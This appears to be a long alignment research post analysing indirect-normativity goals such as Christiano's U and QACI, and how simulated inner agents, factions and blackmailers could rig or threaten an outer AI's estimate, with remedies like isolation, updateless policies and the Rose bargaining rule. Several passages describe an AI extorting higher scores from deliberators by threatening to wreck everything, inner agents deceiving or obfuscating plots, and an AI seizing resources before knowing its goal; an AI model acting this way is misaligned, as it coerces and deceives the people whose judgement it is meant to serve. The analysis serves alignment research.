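Christiano's U takes no input, but it can still reward the outer agent's conduct if the deliberators include the outer agent's code in their calculation. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a simple model of this. One deterministic program, agent(), returns an action. Another, world(), takes no input but calls agent() and returns a number for how well things went. Although world() has only one possible output, that output depends on what agent() returns. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) calls programs like world() "constant programs" and argues that an agent can control them even though they take no input.

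Christiano remarks that the simulated people could watch the AI reasoning about them. The score they give in return could then depend on how the outer agent thinks as well as on what it does. For example, they might give 0.9 to an AI that launched a cautious successor because it had worked out that they would want one, but 0.2 if it had simulated a million suffering people to find that out. The outer agent could probably foresee a condition as simple as "don't hurt anyone in order to learn what we think", and so respond to it.

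The deliberators also need a reason to care about what they would get in return. Leake's fictional characters, who decide to steer the world of whoever is writing them, give a reason based on "realityfluid", a measure of how real a possible world is, or how much it matters. The total amount is fixed. Leake imagines one program that runs every possible computation and gives its later steps less realityfluid, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the step's number. The characters think their author's world probably has much more realityfluid than theirs, so their own future barely matters by comparison. They guess that the author is somebody like them who wants to explain AI alignment, and they carry on explaining it. This resembles one side of an acausal trade, since they infer what the other side wants and provide it without negotiating.

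The character who explains the idea says she would act correctly even if she found out that she existed only in a superintelligence's hypothesis. This may be true of some people, but it is hard to test in advance because a volunteer can only imagine making the discovery.

### Two blocs and one agent

The deliberators may disagree about what to reward. Suppose only one of two rival blocs, X and Y, will control the output, and the outer agent thinks X has a 70% chance and Y has a 30% chance. Each bloc gives a score of 1 to its own favourite action, 0 to its rival's favourite and 0.8 to a compromise, and these scores match how much it values each action. The outer agent's estimates are in the first row of the table.

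| How the blocs score | X's favourite | Compromise | Y's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Y gives the compromise 0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| X gives the compromise 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

If both blocs score honestly, the outer agent chooses the compromise. Y might try to do better by committing to give the compromise 0, but if the outer agent foresees this, it switches to X's favourite, which Y values at 0, compared with 0.8 for the compromise. X gains from the same tactic because the outer agent again chooses X's favourite. With only these three options, the tactic benefits a bloc that has between a 50% and an 80% chance of controlling the output. Above 80%, the bloc gets its favourite without it.

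Y's threat could work if Y could push the outer agent towards a second compromise. Suppose X scores this one at 0.6 and Y scores it at 0.9. If both score honestly, its estimate is 0.69, and the outer agent prefers the first compromise. But if Y gives 0 to the first compromise and exaggerates its score for the second to 1, the estimates become 0.56 and 0.72. The second compromise then narrowly beats X's favourite, at 0.70, and Y gains at X's expense. This works only while X keeps scoring honestly. If X responds by giving 0 to both compromises, X's favourite wins.

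So X can always get its way by rewarding only its favourite. But if it doesn't know in advance that it will be the likelier bloc, it has a reason not to. Suppose the outer agent faces many such choices, and each bloc expects to be the likelier one in half of them. Honest scoring gives each bloc 0.8 every time. If both reward only their favourites, each gets 1 in half the choices and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.5. Both would benefit from agreeing beforehand to score honestly.

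Blocs that can't make agreements might get the same result as if they had made one, provided they reason alike. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses agents in different universes who can neither communicate nor enforce a deal. An agent that promotes its own values gets evidence that similar agents are promoting theirs, so their efforts may cancel out. Similarly, a bloc that commits to a hard line before knowing its chances should expect its rival to do the same.

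However, they may not wait long enough to reason like this. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that acausal bargaining gives agents strong incentives to commit as soon as possible, so they have to decide how much to think first. The incentive could be stronger in a goal computation because the outer agent may be able to follow only the early years. Deliberators with ten thousand years to reflect might therefore make their most important commitments in the first week.

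It is also hard to tell which of these tactics are threats. In the comments on *an argument against indirect normativity*, one reader doubted that blackmail could be clearly distinguished from ordinary bargaining, and suspected that people mostly use the word when someone has driven a very unfair bargain with them. For example, bloc Y might give the compromise 0 because it sincerely hates it or because it wants to force a better offer, and the outer agent's estimate is 0.56 either way. Leake hopes that a bargaining rule designed to resist threats would help. Another reader asked whether people would want an AI that never used blackmail, if blackmailing Alice for a dollar could save Bob from suffering. Well-meaning deliberators might ask the same about their own threats.

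### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the agents in the clock and sculpture example, who each give up something they want, the deliberators give up nothing, because writing a 1 is as easy as writing a 0. This removes the usual temptation to cheat, since they save nothing by withholding a reward that the outer agent has earned.

It also makes threats easier to carry out. The wiki article *updateless decision theory* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Bob then steals a small amount, carrying out the threat would do Alice more harm than good, so standard game theory says she shouldn't do it, and Bob may have counted on that. A deliberator who has threatened to write a 0 doesn't have Alice's reason to back down.

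The outer agent can't check whether the deliberators keep their side of the trade, because nobody will ever finish computing U. Agents in a pure acausal trade can't check either, but they make up for it by predicting each other, and here the deliberators can predict the outer agent much better than it can predict them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by running their opponent's code. Each program acts without running a simulation a small fraction of the time, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. If that fraction is 5%, a chain of nested simulations contains 20 runs on average. In this case, only the deliberators could use this method to check on the other side.

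The outer agent wants nothing from our world except a high score, so it has no reason to hold back from a partner it distrusts, as a human trader might. If launching the cautious successor has a 1% chance of earning a 1 and every other action is certain to earn 0, it will launch the successor. Honest deliberators therefore need only a little of its trust, and the same is true of anyone else in the goal computation. A hostile faction with a small chance of controlling the output could direct the outer agent on any question where the deliberators were indifferent, or where the outer agent couldn't tell what they wanted.

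For these reasons, the relationship looks more like that between an employer and a worker who wants only this employer's money than like a trade between equals. "Trade" fits better if the outer agent can hold out for better terms, which depends on how it makes decisions.

### What different kinds of agent would do

A causal agent evaluates its actions only by what they cause. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that such agents won't cooperate with anyone they can't interact with. The outer agent's physical actions can't cause an abstract computation to have a different result, so if it reasons causally about Christiano's U, it has no reason to prefer building a utopia to any other action.

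There is an exception if the outer agent thinks it might be the copy that the deliberators are running. Inside the computation, the copy's action does cause the deliberators to write one number instead of another. *Karma Tests* relies on a similar uncertainty to argue that simulators might be able to bribe a causal paperclip maximiser, even though causal agents don't initiate acausal trades.

Scoring actions directly, as QACI does, avoids the problem. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano proposes defining the goal as how good he would judge each action to be after idealised reflection. He thinks this may be easier than judging whole possible worlds. The judgement also needs to be only as wise as the AI that uses it, because consequences the AI can't foresee won't affect its choice. A causal agent can then take the scores as fixed and choose the action with the highest expected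 score. The deliberators still influence it acausally through the scores they assign, but it doesn't bargain with them.

An evidential agent treats its action as evidence, even about things the action doesn't cause. *Anthropic decision theory* says that two such agents could cooperate if they thought they were likely to reach the same decision. The outer agent only needs to think that building a utopia is good evidence of a high U, which is true if the deliberators can predict the agent's action and they reward utopias.

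But an evidential agent can be worse off if it learns U before acting. If it worked out that U was 0.9, it would expect 0.9 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to build the utopia. Deliberators who foresaw this would not have written 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the agent that simulates its predictor misses out on the million for a similar reason.

Dai's theory, which became known as updateless decision theory, was designed for cases like this. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he proposed that an agent choose its output by considering how every program it cares about would run given each possible output. These include programs that contain a copy of the agent, or anything else that must give the same answer. When the agent receives new information, it discards only the possibilities that its choice doesn't affect.

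One of Dai's examples involves a coin toss and an accurate predictor called Omega. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. An agent that has seen the coin land heads gains nothing by paying. An updateless agent pays anyway, because a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Similarly, an updateless agent would keep building the utopia after learning that U was 0.9, because the deliberators wrote 0.9 in response to that policy.

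However, an updateless agent might also use threats to get higher scores. Suppose the deliberators plan to give 0.8 to a decent world and 1 to an excellent one that the outer agent doesn't know how to build. The outer agent could adopt the policy of building the decent world if they give that world a 1 and wrecking everything if they don't. Giving in does the deliberators no harm in the short run, since they only have to write a different number. But if they reward whatever the outer agent demands, it can no longer use the scores to learn which worlds are better.

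The deliberators could adopt a policy of giving 0 to any AI that makes such demands. An outer agent that foresaw this would gain nothing by making them. In a critical review of the closely related functional decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar recommendation that blackmail victims let the secret out instead of paying. This policy discourages blackmailers who can predict it, but it leaves the victim worse off when one goes ahead anyway. Yudkowsky, commenting on *an argument against indirect normativity* in 2013, wrote that nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail. He added that a causal AI is also vulnerable if it meets agents that can make credible commitments.

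The two sides may not use the same decision theory. The designers can write the outer agent's, but the deliberators are people, and a person who reasoned causally might conclude that nothing he typed could affect the world outside. He might then type nothing, or a random number. Even two agents willing to cooperate can fail if their rules for recognising a partner don't match. *Anthropic decision theory* illustrates this with an imaginary brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other. They need not cooperate with the bearers of another brand, even if the two brands are otherwise identical.

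It adds that a common ancestor of the agents would want all of them to take every such brand. The designers are in roughly this position, because they build the outer agent and choose the first deliberator. They could choose somebody who accepts acausal reasoning and explain the outer agent's decision rule to him before they record his brain. They can't brief inner agents they didn't intend to include, but an agent that a search selected for its skill at influencing predictors might not need it.

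## Is a rough estimate of extrapolated volition good enough to act on?

If a crude estimate were enough to tell good actions from terrible ones, the outer agent could act without following the deliberators in detail, and inner agents would have few chances to mislead it. Several people who have designed goals of this kind think a crude estimate would help a lot.

Christiano required only that his goal be "not terrible", so the outer agent only has to avoid whatever people today already suspect the deliberators would condemn. In the 2012 discussion he said that the AI mainly has to realise what is going on in the definition, and can then learn more by watching living people or asking them. He added that the process has to work for the reasons its designers believe it works. If the deliberators reached a good answer in a way nobody had foreseen, an AI that reasoned as we do would predict them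 wrongly.

*The formal goal is a pointer* is more confident. It predicts that a capable AI given a sound definition will quickly see that the goal "mostly just reduces to human values" and start building a utopia. It also predicts that if the designers got the definition wrong, the AI will see that just as quickly and maximise whatever they specified by mistake. One reader compared the definition to the phrase "the contents of this box", which refers to something even if nobody knows what is inside. That seems right, but to choose an action, the AI also needs to know something about what the definition refers to.

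In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a character objects that people can guess each other's thoughts because they are all human, whereas an AI is alien. The reply is that an AI could use humans as one more computing resource. Leake doesn't expect it to need them much, but takes this option as proof that reasonable answers are within its reach. Leake's first AI would have trouble using humans this way itself, since it sits in a box and halts after one action. But that action could be to launch a successor that asks people before doing anything drastic, so the first AI's own estimate might only need to be good enough to recognise that launching it is sensible.

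Kosoy argued that even an alien mind could learn what people value. Suppose humans met the Zerg, an intelligent and cooperative species with its own values and biases. Thousands of brilliant people studying the Zerg for generations would presumably learn what they want. Dai asked what the researchers should do if many Zerg thought their values depended on philosophical problems they hadn't solved. The researchers could wait for the Zerg to solve them, try to formalise good philosophical reasoning and apply computing power, or trust their own philosophical judgement. Working out values that depend on unsolved problems is harder than learning what the Zerg say they want now, and extrapolated volition requires the outer agent to do it.

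### The same goal behind a hash

Dai suggested hiding the brain recording behind a cryptographic hash, which leaves U unchanged but prevents an AI that can't break the hash from inferring that torture is bad. Two definitions can therefore have the same true output but lead a limited agent to very different estimates, so a precise definition is not necessarily usable.

Christiano's original proposal included a fallback for an AI that couldn't reason as people do: it could recognise that humans predict one another well, then imitate their reasoning or ask them. Dai quoted this passage when he raised the hash example, and objected that an AI would need a usable model of a human before it could imitate human reasoning. He found it implausible that an AI starting with roughly the computing power needed to emulate a brain could build such a model early on, even from the unhashed recording.

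Borrowing human models also requires the AI to connect a mathematical object with the physical world. A living woman's views on torture are evidence about H only if H resembles her. To know that, the AI has to work out that somebody scanned a human brain and put the data into its goal. Christiano called this the "sketchy part" because he thought the AI might be unable to make the inference. He also thought it might use a universal prior to reason about its surroundings, decide that it was in a simulation whose makers had perverse motives, and draw very different conclusions from what it saw. In that case, agents in simple universes could affect the estimate even if the definition had picked out the right person.

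Christiano later acknowledged that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about his 2012 definition. He outlined a replacement that relies on questions the AI should find easier. Some are simple predictions about people in the real world under their AI's protection, and others are predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. People could pass the decision to their future selves or successors, who could pass it on again. Dai objected that this chain might lead to people in very improbable futures, whom the AI would have no practical need to understand. Christiano hoped to avoid this by delegating only to people much like those who would actually exist.

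Dai's doubt about early AIs looks weaker than it did in 2012. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that developers now begin by training AIs on a vast amount of human writing, so the AIs have to understand concepts like honesty and harmlessness very early. A comment on the forum post *Alignment* says language models are already good at the encyclopaedic part of knowing human values. An outer agent built from such a model wouldn't need to decode a brain recording to learn that people hate torture. But it would have learned this from what people have written so far, which is much weaker evidence of what they would conclude after ten thousand years than of what they value now.

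### Acting before the goal is clear

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2012 discussion, coined the term "eventually friendly AI" for an AI whose goal is correct but so complicated that the AI is at first very unsure what the goal is. More computing power, energy and raw material would help with almost any goal, so such an AI can be confident it should gather them long before it knows what they are for. Nesov feared that in gathering them it would sacrifice things it later discovered it valued. In the worst case, it would never finish working out its goal and would consume the universe without producing anything of value.

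Another participant noted that any AI with a sufficiently complicated goal could have this problem. Nesov agreed, but thought it was worse for designs that start with no understanding of human values, because nothing guides the AI morally in the meantime.

A little understanding might be enough to prevent the worst outcome. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could harness the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the deliberators would regard destroying humanity as losing half of everything valuable. Destroying humanity would then lose 0.5% of all value in expectation, about ten million times the value of the sunlight the AI would gain.

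However, this AI needs some reason to think that the deliberators would want humanity to survive. An AI that knew only the hashed definition would have no more reason to expect this than the opposite. The calculation also assumes that the AI can already use the Sun's energy. While it is confined to Earth, people may be living where it would build its first power stations.

In the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, Dai asked how an AI that didn't fully understand its values could avoid catastrophic mistakes yet be confident enough to do anything useful. The post's author replied that this was largely a human problem, because people are powerful and overconfident, whereas an AI would probably be much more rational for its level of intelligence. The author was only 60% confident of this and would not want to stake the fate of the universe on it. Another reader pointed out that an AI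 able to guess correctly about such elaborate simulations could also guess correctly about nanotechnology. If so, developers might have a dangerous AI before they have one that understands the goal well.

### What makes an approximation valid?

Kosoy thought predicting very long deliberation was worth exploring, but noted that if exact prediction is infeasible, someone has to specify what counts as a valid approximation. This may be hard to do without specifying the goal in some other way. For example, a prediction might get every word of the deliberators' conclusion right except for a missing "not". We can call this a bad approximation only if we already know which differences matter, and the goal computation was supposed to determine that.

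Christiano answered that the AI wouldn't need a separate notion of approximation, because it would maximise U given its uncertainty about U and treat a prediction of the debate as evidence about U. This seems to describe correctly what the outer agent is trying to do, but the agent's behaviour then depends on how well it judges the reliability of its evidence.

Suppose an agent chooses among a million actions that all have a true score of 0.5, and its estimates have independent random errors, typically of about 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.99. An agent that took this estimate at face value would think it had found a nearly perfect action, but one that knew how noisy its estimates were, and how little the true scores varied, would discount nearly all of the apparent advantage.

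The outer agent has no obvious way to learn how large its errors are. In the same exchange with Kosoy, a critic discussed a different method, which infers people's values from their behaviour. The critic noted that we can test short-term predictions of what people will do, but get no such feedback on a theory of their values. Similarly, an outer agent could test its predictions of week-long debates between living people, but not of debates lasting ten thousand years. Inner agents could also make the errors less random. Since the outer agent picks the action with the highest estimate, an inner agent only needs to inflate the estimate for one of the million actions to change the outer agent's choice.

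### Four ways to approximate a deliberation

Nobody seems to have compared approximation methods by how much room they leave for inner agents. The comparison below is new. It is based on the arguments above, and no experiment or theorem tests it directly.

| Method | Inner agents involved | What they could exploit | Effect of more computation on the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the first part exactly | The early deliberators and anything they have created | The stopping point | Usually shrinks it, with setbacks |
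| Simulate the whole coarsely | Imitations of the deliberators | Differences between the imitation and the original | Widens it, then shrinks it |
| Reason in the abstract | Only agents whose choices figure in the reasoning | Promises and threats that are easy to predict | Probably widens it at first |
| Survey real people | None, unless the AI predicts the answers in detail | The AI's reliance on predicted answers | Little, until prediction replaces asking |

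How much we would learn from running only the first part of the extrapolation depends on how quickly reflection improves the answers. Christiano, discussing idealisation in general, liked the idea of "baby steps", each of which endorses the next. He thought further steps would soon lose their value, once the first few had dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems. A short run might therefore be a good guide to easy questions but a poor guide to hard ones, on which a temporary majority has the most to gain from where the run stops.

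A longer run can give a worse estimate than a shorter one. Suppose the deliberators accidentally create a hostile AI in year 60 and defeat it in year 90. An outer agent that stops the run at year 50 never encounters the hostile AI. If the agent stops at year 80, it finds the hostile AI in charge and may mistake that AI's verdicts for those of the deliberation. If it stops at year 100, it learns that the deliberators defeated the hostile AI.

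Developers could already try a crude simulation of extrapolated volition by having language models debate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on four kinds of task: estimating a physical quantity, matching human verdicts in expert evaluation, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger agent, and forecasting. When the models came from different families, deliberation improved their judgement more than simply combining their answers did. This is encouraging evidence that even crude deliberators can correct one another. But every task had an answer to compare the results with, and nobody has such an answer for U.

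A debate between models may also differ systematically from the debate it stands in for. According to a comment on *Alignment*, the kind of text people want from an aligned superintelligence exists on the internet today only as fabrication, so a powerful language model asked to predict such text will predict a fabrication. The imitation deliberators could then have aims from fiction.

The crudest approximation, such as a tally of how often each opinion wins, contains nobody who could plan. With more computing power, the approximation might contain characters who understood their situation and could plan, but who still differed from the deliberators. These characters have the strongest motive to mislead the outer agent, because they control none of the true output. They would lose that motive only when the simulation became accurate enough for them to behave as the deliberators do. If an outer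 agent had a lot of computing power, but far too little for an exact run, its approximation would probably fall between the tally and that level of accuracy.

Without simulating anyone, an outer agent can argue that people who hate torture will probably go on hating it. Conclusions like this are hard for inner agents to influence, but there may be few of this kind. *Deliberation as a method to find the actual preferences* surveys the proposed forms of deliberation and finds each underdetermined in many ways. An argument that assumes only that people reflect for a long time therefore has to hold for every version of deliberation.

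To reach more detailed conclusions, the outer agent has to consider what particular inner agents would choose, which gives an advantage to agents that are easy to reason about. A short program that always scores 0 unless it gets its way is more predictable than a parliament, so the estimate may include its threat long before it includes the parliament's response. An outer agent that never thinks about a blackmailer in any detail is safe from it. With more computation, the outer agent can follow the threat, but it may need much more to find out whether the blackmailer will ever have the power to carry it out.

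**Surveying real people.** No inner agent can affect what a living person says in an interview, though other people and the outer agent can. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes an agent that can predict the answer to "Should I do action A?" and so has a reason to avoid the question or word it to get a different answer. But that agent will acquire new values from the answers, whereas the outer agent already has a fixed goal and uses the answers only as evidence about that goal. The outer agent would have the same motive only if its designers made people's answers part of the goal.

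Honest answers can still mislead the outer agent about a person's values. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) argue that human feedback becomes less reliable as AIs become more capable, and they propose modelling what the evaluator believes the AI is doing to interpret the feedback correctly. For example, someone who approves a rocket design without noticing the treacherous code in it has not approved the code. Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, the outer agent would sometimes be unable to tell which values lay behind an answer. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears.

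People also answer slowly. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano suggests that a machine could ask for his help with 1% of questions and predict his answers to the other 99%. If the predictor simulated him in detail, 99% of his experiences of answering would take place inside it, and the survey would contain an inner agent after all. The simulated Christiano could do little harm as long as the prediction was accurate, since he would give the same answers as the real one.

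Christiano's later definition, which uses a chain of future people, gives those people a stronger motive to mislead the AI. The AI compares possible futures partly by predicting whether the people in them would be satisfied. Suppose the people in one of these futures discover that the AI did something terrible early on. If they admit this, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they may claim to be happy. Christiano raised this problem and didn't see a clear way to handle it.

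More computation would help the outer agent predict what people would say, but it would not turn their present opinions into considered ones. Suppose a survey gives the fast successor a score of 0.2 and a simulated debate gives it 0.9. The debaters may have understood something that people today have missed, or a faction may have rigged the debate. An outer agent that always sided with the survey would be safe from the faction, but it would have no reason to simulate the debate.

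## What would prevent or limit the influence?

An outer agent that ignores simulated debates can't be misled by a rigged one, but it also loses anything the debaters got right. The proposed remedies are meant to lose less of it, and each targets one or more of the five premises behind the influence argument.

### Isolation

Designers can keep the outer agent's inputs out of the goal computation, as QACI does. They can also ask the deliberators not to run copies of the outer agent, as some participants in the 2012 discussion wanted. Both rules are meant to keep inner agents from predicting how the outer agent forms its estimate, which they would need to do to influence it.

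Without inputs, the deliberators can't easily tailor a message to a particular outer agent. But they know that an agent with far less computing power than theirs is trying to predict them, and that a short conclusion reached early is easier to predict than a long one reached late. A faction could therefore hold its vote in the first year and publish the result in one line, without knowing anything else about the outer agent.

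Isolation also makes the deliberators worse at their job, since they can't score an action well without knowing what it would do. QACI isolates them only partly. In Leake's version, the person's reply can be a function that receives details such as where in the world the formula found the original question. Without these details, the formula would have to search for the right place again for every new question, and the errors would accumulate.

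### Learning everything the inner agents know

In Jessica Taylor's rocket model, the alien adviser can influence the agent simulating it because the adviser knows two working designs and the agent knows neither. Her remedy, in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, is a method of logical reasoning that updates on every logical fact any part of it computes. Anything a simulated adviser worked out would immediately be available to the whole system. This remedy is aimed at the premise that the estimate depends on what inner agents do, because an adviser's choice of message would no longer matter.

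The earlier example of rigged verdicts illustrates how much this remedy could help. When a faction rigs 20% of the verdicts on action B, an outer agent that sees only the verdicts averages 0.78. Whether the faction is in charge is a fact in the simulation, and an outer agent that knew it would follow the honest verdicts and choose action A whenever the verdict was rigged, which would raise its average to 0.82. If the faction had also worked out whether B was good, the outer agent would know that too and average 0.85, as it would with no faction. The remedy doesn't stop the deliberators from influencing the estimate through their sincere decisions, and the designers wouldn't want it to.

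Taylor thought such a reasoner could be impossible mainly if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to learn certain facts unrelated to those agents, and there were no way to update on their thoughts directly. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, would then fail, because agents with some goals could not think efficiently without relying on agents with different goals.

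Cryptography gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Obfuscation could scramble an unwanted agent's useful work together with its scheming. According to *Open question*, no efficient procedure could then turn the whole into a smaller circuit that still solved the problem. A later review of the post notes that it led to a promising framework for showing that even the smallest circuits can contain such agents. Deliberators with an unlimited computer could scramble their planning on purpose, and the outer agent might then compute every step of a plot without understanding any of them. It could treat secrecy as a bad sign, but honest deliberators may also want privacy.

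Taylor later thought that an efficient agent would have to use some resources to guard against its own parts. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* explains why the amount could be large. If the world uses 10% more resources for security against nations, each nation uses 10% more for security against cities, and so on down to the parts of cells, the increases multiply, so ten levels would raise the total by a factor of about 2.6. One reader thought this was unlikely to be an unrecoverable problem in practice, but that it would prevent anyone from proving that a protected agent can be as efficient as an unprotected one.

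An outer agent cares only about a mathematical object, so Taylor expects it to guard against attacks that are possible on an idealised computer, but not against attacks on the real one. In a "row hammer" attack, for example, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. The definition of U doesn't refer to memory chips, so the designers would have to protect against such attacks themselves.

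Preventing the unwanted agents from arising would be simpler. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* suggests searching only among programs too simple to contain them, such as three-layer networks with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. Another suggestion is that an AI should create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. Neither suggestion helps much if the outer agent has to follow a debate. Such simple programs probably can't represent the debaters in any detail, and an accurate simulation of the debaters will have their goals, even if the outer agent's goals differ.

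### Settling the policy first

Threats need a different remedy, because they can work even on an outer agent that knows everything the inner agents know. Suppose the cautious successor would score 0.8 and the fast one 0.3, but a blackmailer in the goal computation commits to scoring the cautious one 0. An outer agent that foresees this will launch the fast successor, since 0.3 is better than 0.

If the AI had committed beforehand to ignoring threats, a blackmailer who could predict this would have gained nothing by making one, and the cautious successor would have scored 0.8. Some blackmailers might threaten it anyway. But if all of them would threaten an agent that gives in, ignoring threats is the better policy as long as fewer than 62.5% go ahead (0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3). This is an objection to the premise that inner agents gain something by influencing the AI.

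The outer agent has to choose its policy without using the fact that this particular blackmailer goes ahead, because once it takes that fact for granted, ignoring the threat only brings a loss. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, asks what beliefs it could use instead. The missing piece is a *thin logical prior*, a set of beliefs that leaves out most logical facts but is rich enough to judge policies. Thinking longer about the prior must not add logical facts to it. However, the prior has to include roughly what each policy would lead to, and the policies must be able to use later computations.

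For an outer agent, these requirements conflict sharply. Its prior should leave out the blackmailer's determination but include the deliberators' dislike of torture, even though both follow from the same definition of U. Benson-Tilsen suspects that what makes a thin prior good may depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone can't settle the question.

Logical inductors don't provide a good way to determine what they would have believed if a logical fact had been different. For example, an inductor's price for a claim about the 10^100th binary digit of π will be about 50% on day 10, but close to 0 or 1 by day 10^100, because the traders will have worked out the digit by then. An agent could instead compute a small set of beliefs once and let those beliefs decide everything it computes afterwards. This would be stable, but we could predict little about the agent except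 that it does whatever seemed best at that one moment.

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's post was more worried about the traders. Some of them may predict badly on purpose to influence us, so we might not trust an inductor's judgement even after it has had more than enough time to learn everything we know. An outer agent that took its prior from such a market could be influenced by inner agents before it settled on any policy.

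Leaving facts out also has dangers. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, on updateless decision theory, argues that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, because something odd in the prior will make it obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". The strangers in simple universes could easily be these gods. An outer agent might prove that they control none of the true output and still serve them, because its original prior gave them some chance of controlling it. A commenter on the post asks why a reasonable prior wouldn't prevent this, since ordinary Bayesians could also give up apples for life in the hope that a god will reward them after death.

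The post's solution is to let the agent be somewhat updateless but make it accept more and more of what it has observed, so that it eventually has to "face facts". That seems sensible for an agent that acts over a long period. It may not help an AI like Leake's, which acts once, possibly before it has to accept the relevant fact.

Researchers are still working out the formal theory. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one of them told Wei Dai that he or she had spent several months working with Abram Demski on a version based on logical inductors, and that they had run into obstacles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when updateless agents keep their properties over time. An outer agent would need something like this to stick to its policy while improving itself.

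### A bargaining rule that resists threats

Leake's formula originally takes a weighted average of the scoring functions it finds. To deal with aliens and hostile AIs that forge answers, Leake considers replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Rose is meant to leave inner agents with nothing to gain from making threats, much as a policy of ignoring threats would.

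Suppose Bob plays the drums at night, which is worth $41 to him and nothing to his neighbour Alice. A quiet night is worth $30 to him and $60 to her. Quiet is better overall, so Alice should pay Bob to stop. Under Rose, Bob gets exactly the $41 he could get by drumming, so Alice pays him $11 and is left with $49.

Now suppose Bob buys a machine that can do Alice $1,000 worth of harm at no cost to him. An older rule, which starts from what would happen if each side tried to do as well as possible *relative to the other*, would let Bob demand $535.50. Under Rose, Alice still pays $11, because the machine doesn't improve the best outcome Bob can get for himself. When both sides can act, Rose averages over who moves first. Its inventor proved that the power to destroy what others value never changes the result, and that everyone gets at least as much as they could guarantee alone.

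The first guarantee covers only harm that is equally bad for the victim whatever the victim does. Threats in a goal computation are usually conditional, since the blackmailer gives a 0 only to the actions it dislikes. Conditional threats still benefit the blackmailer under Rose, but in proportion to what it would gain by carrying them out, not to the damage. If Bob could make himself $10 better off in a way that cost Alice $100, she would pay him about $10 not to. Rose's inventor later reported a different rule that provably avoids this problem, but hadn't finished working it out.

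The blocs' scoring functions also have no common currency such as dollars. Rose therefore requires an exchange rate between one bloc's points and another's, and several rates may work. In the earlier example of two blocs, each bloc scores its own favourite at 1 and its rival's at 0. The first compromise gets 0.8 from both blocs, and the second gets 0.6 from X and 0.9 from Y. An outcome qualifies under Rose if, at some exchange rate, it has the highest total and both blocs fall equally far short of their best result. At one to one, the first compromise has the highest total, and each bloc is 0.2 short. If a point for Y counts as much as four for X, the second compromise has the highest total, and each bloc is 0.4 short, measured in X's points. Both compromises therefore qualify, and the blocs would have to bargain again over which to take.

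Rose also uses the reported scores without checking them, so a bloc can still exaggerate its scores. Leake suggests other rules that might discourage this, such as giving each scoring function a limited supply of votes or giving less weight to extreme ratings. Any such rule also makes the outer agent's task harder, because the agent has to estimate the result of the bargaining as well as the scores. Nobody has shown how to compute Rose efficiently for many parties.

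### Less deliberation

Designers can also give the inner agents less time and fewer tools. If the deliberation were short enough for the outer agent to compute in full, its estimate would equal the true output, and nobody could gain by making them differ. A modest deliberation might be enough if the deliberators only had to judge actions, which are "close to home", as Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Judging whole worlds might take so much thought that the deliberators became very different people.

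However, a short deliberation can give the wrong people control of the true output. An example is the faction that holds a majority for the first fifty years but expects to lose the argument by year 300. If the designers stopped the deliberation at year 50, the faction would have no reason to mislead the outer agent, because its opinion would be the right answer by definition.

Redundancy protects against accidents without shortening reflection. If each of three instances has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority will go wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Leake's formula would also skip any final answer that doesn't evaluate to the right kind of mathematics and go on to the next. But the instances are the same person in the same week, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead them all. The formula wouldn't skip the resulting answer, because it would still be valid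 mathematics.

The deliberators could also agree not to build AIs. This would exclude the clearest cases, such as trying every program up to a million bits long, but a search for a good economic model might still turn up an agent. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, where a rule that excludes one type of unwanted agent may let in the most similar type that the rule doesn't cover. A broader ban on large searches would be safer, but it would remove much of the reason for giving the deliberators an unlimited computer. In QACI, an agreement among the deliberators also wouldn't bind strangers elsewhere in the world, who might launch an AI during the week of answering.

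### People who might really exist

Christiano's later definition of utility doesn't need the unlimited computer. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report he co-wrote about getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. In one of its examples, an AI guarding a vault might know that somebody has tampered with the sensors. The definition assumes that researchers have solved this problem and can get honest answers to simple questions about possible futures.

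A person today judges only how the next 24 hours would go for them and whom they would trust to judge what comes next. By default, this delegate is a slightly later version of themselves. The delegate chooses another delegate in the same way, and so on. After 10,000 daily steps, the delegate might be the same person 27 years later, able to evaluate consequences that they couldn't have understood at the start.

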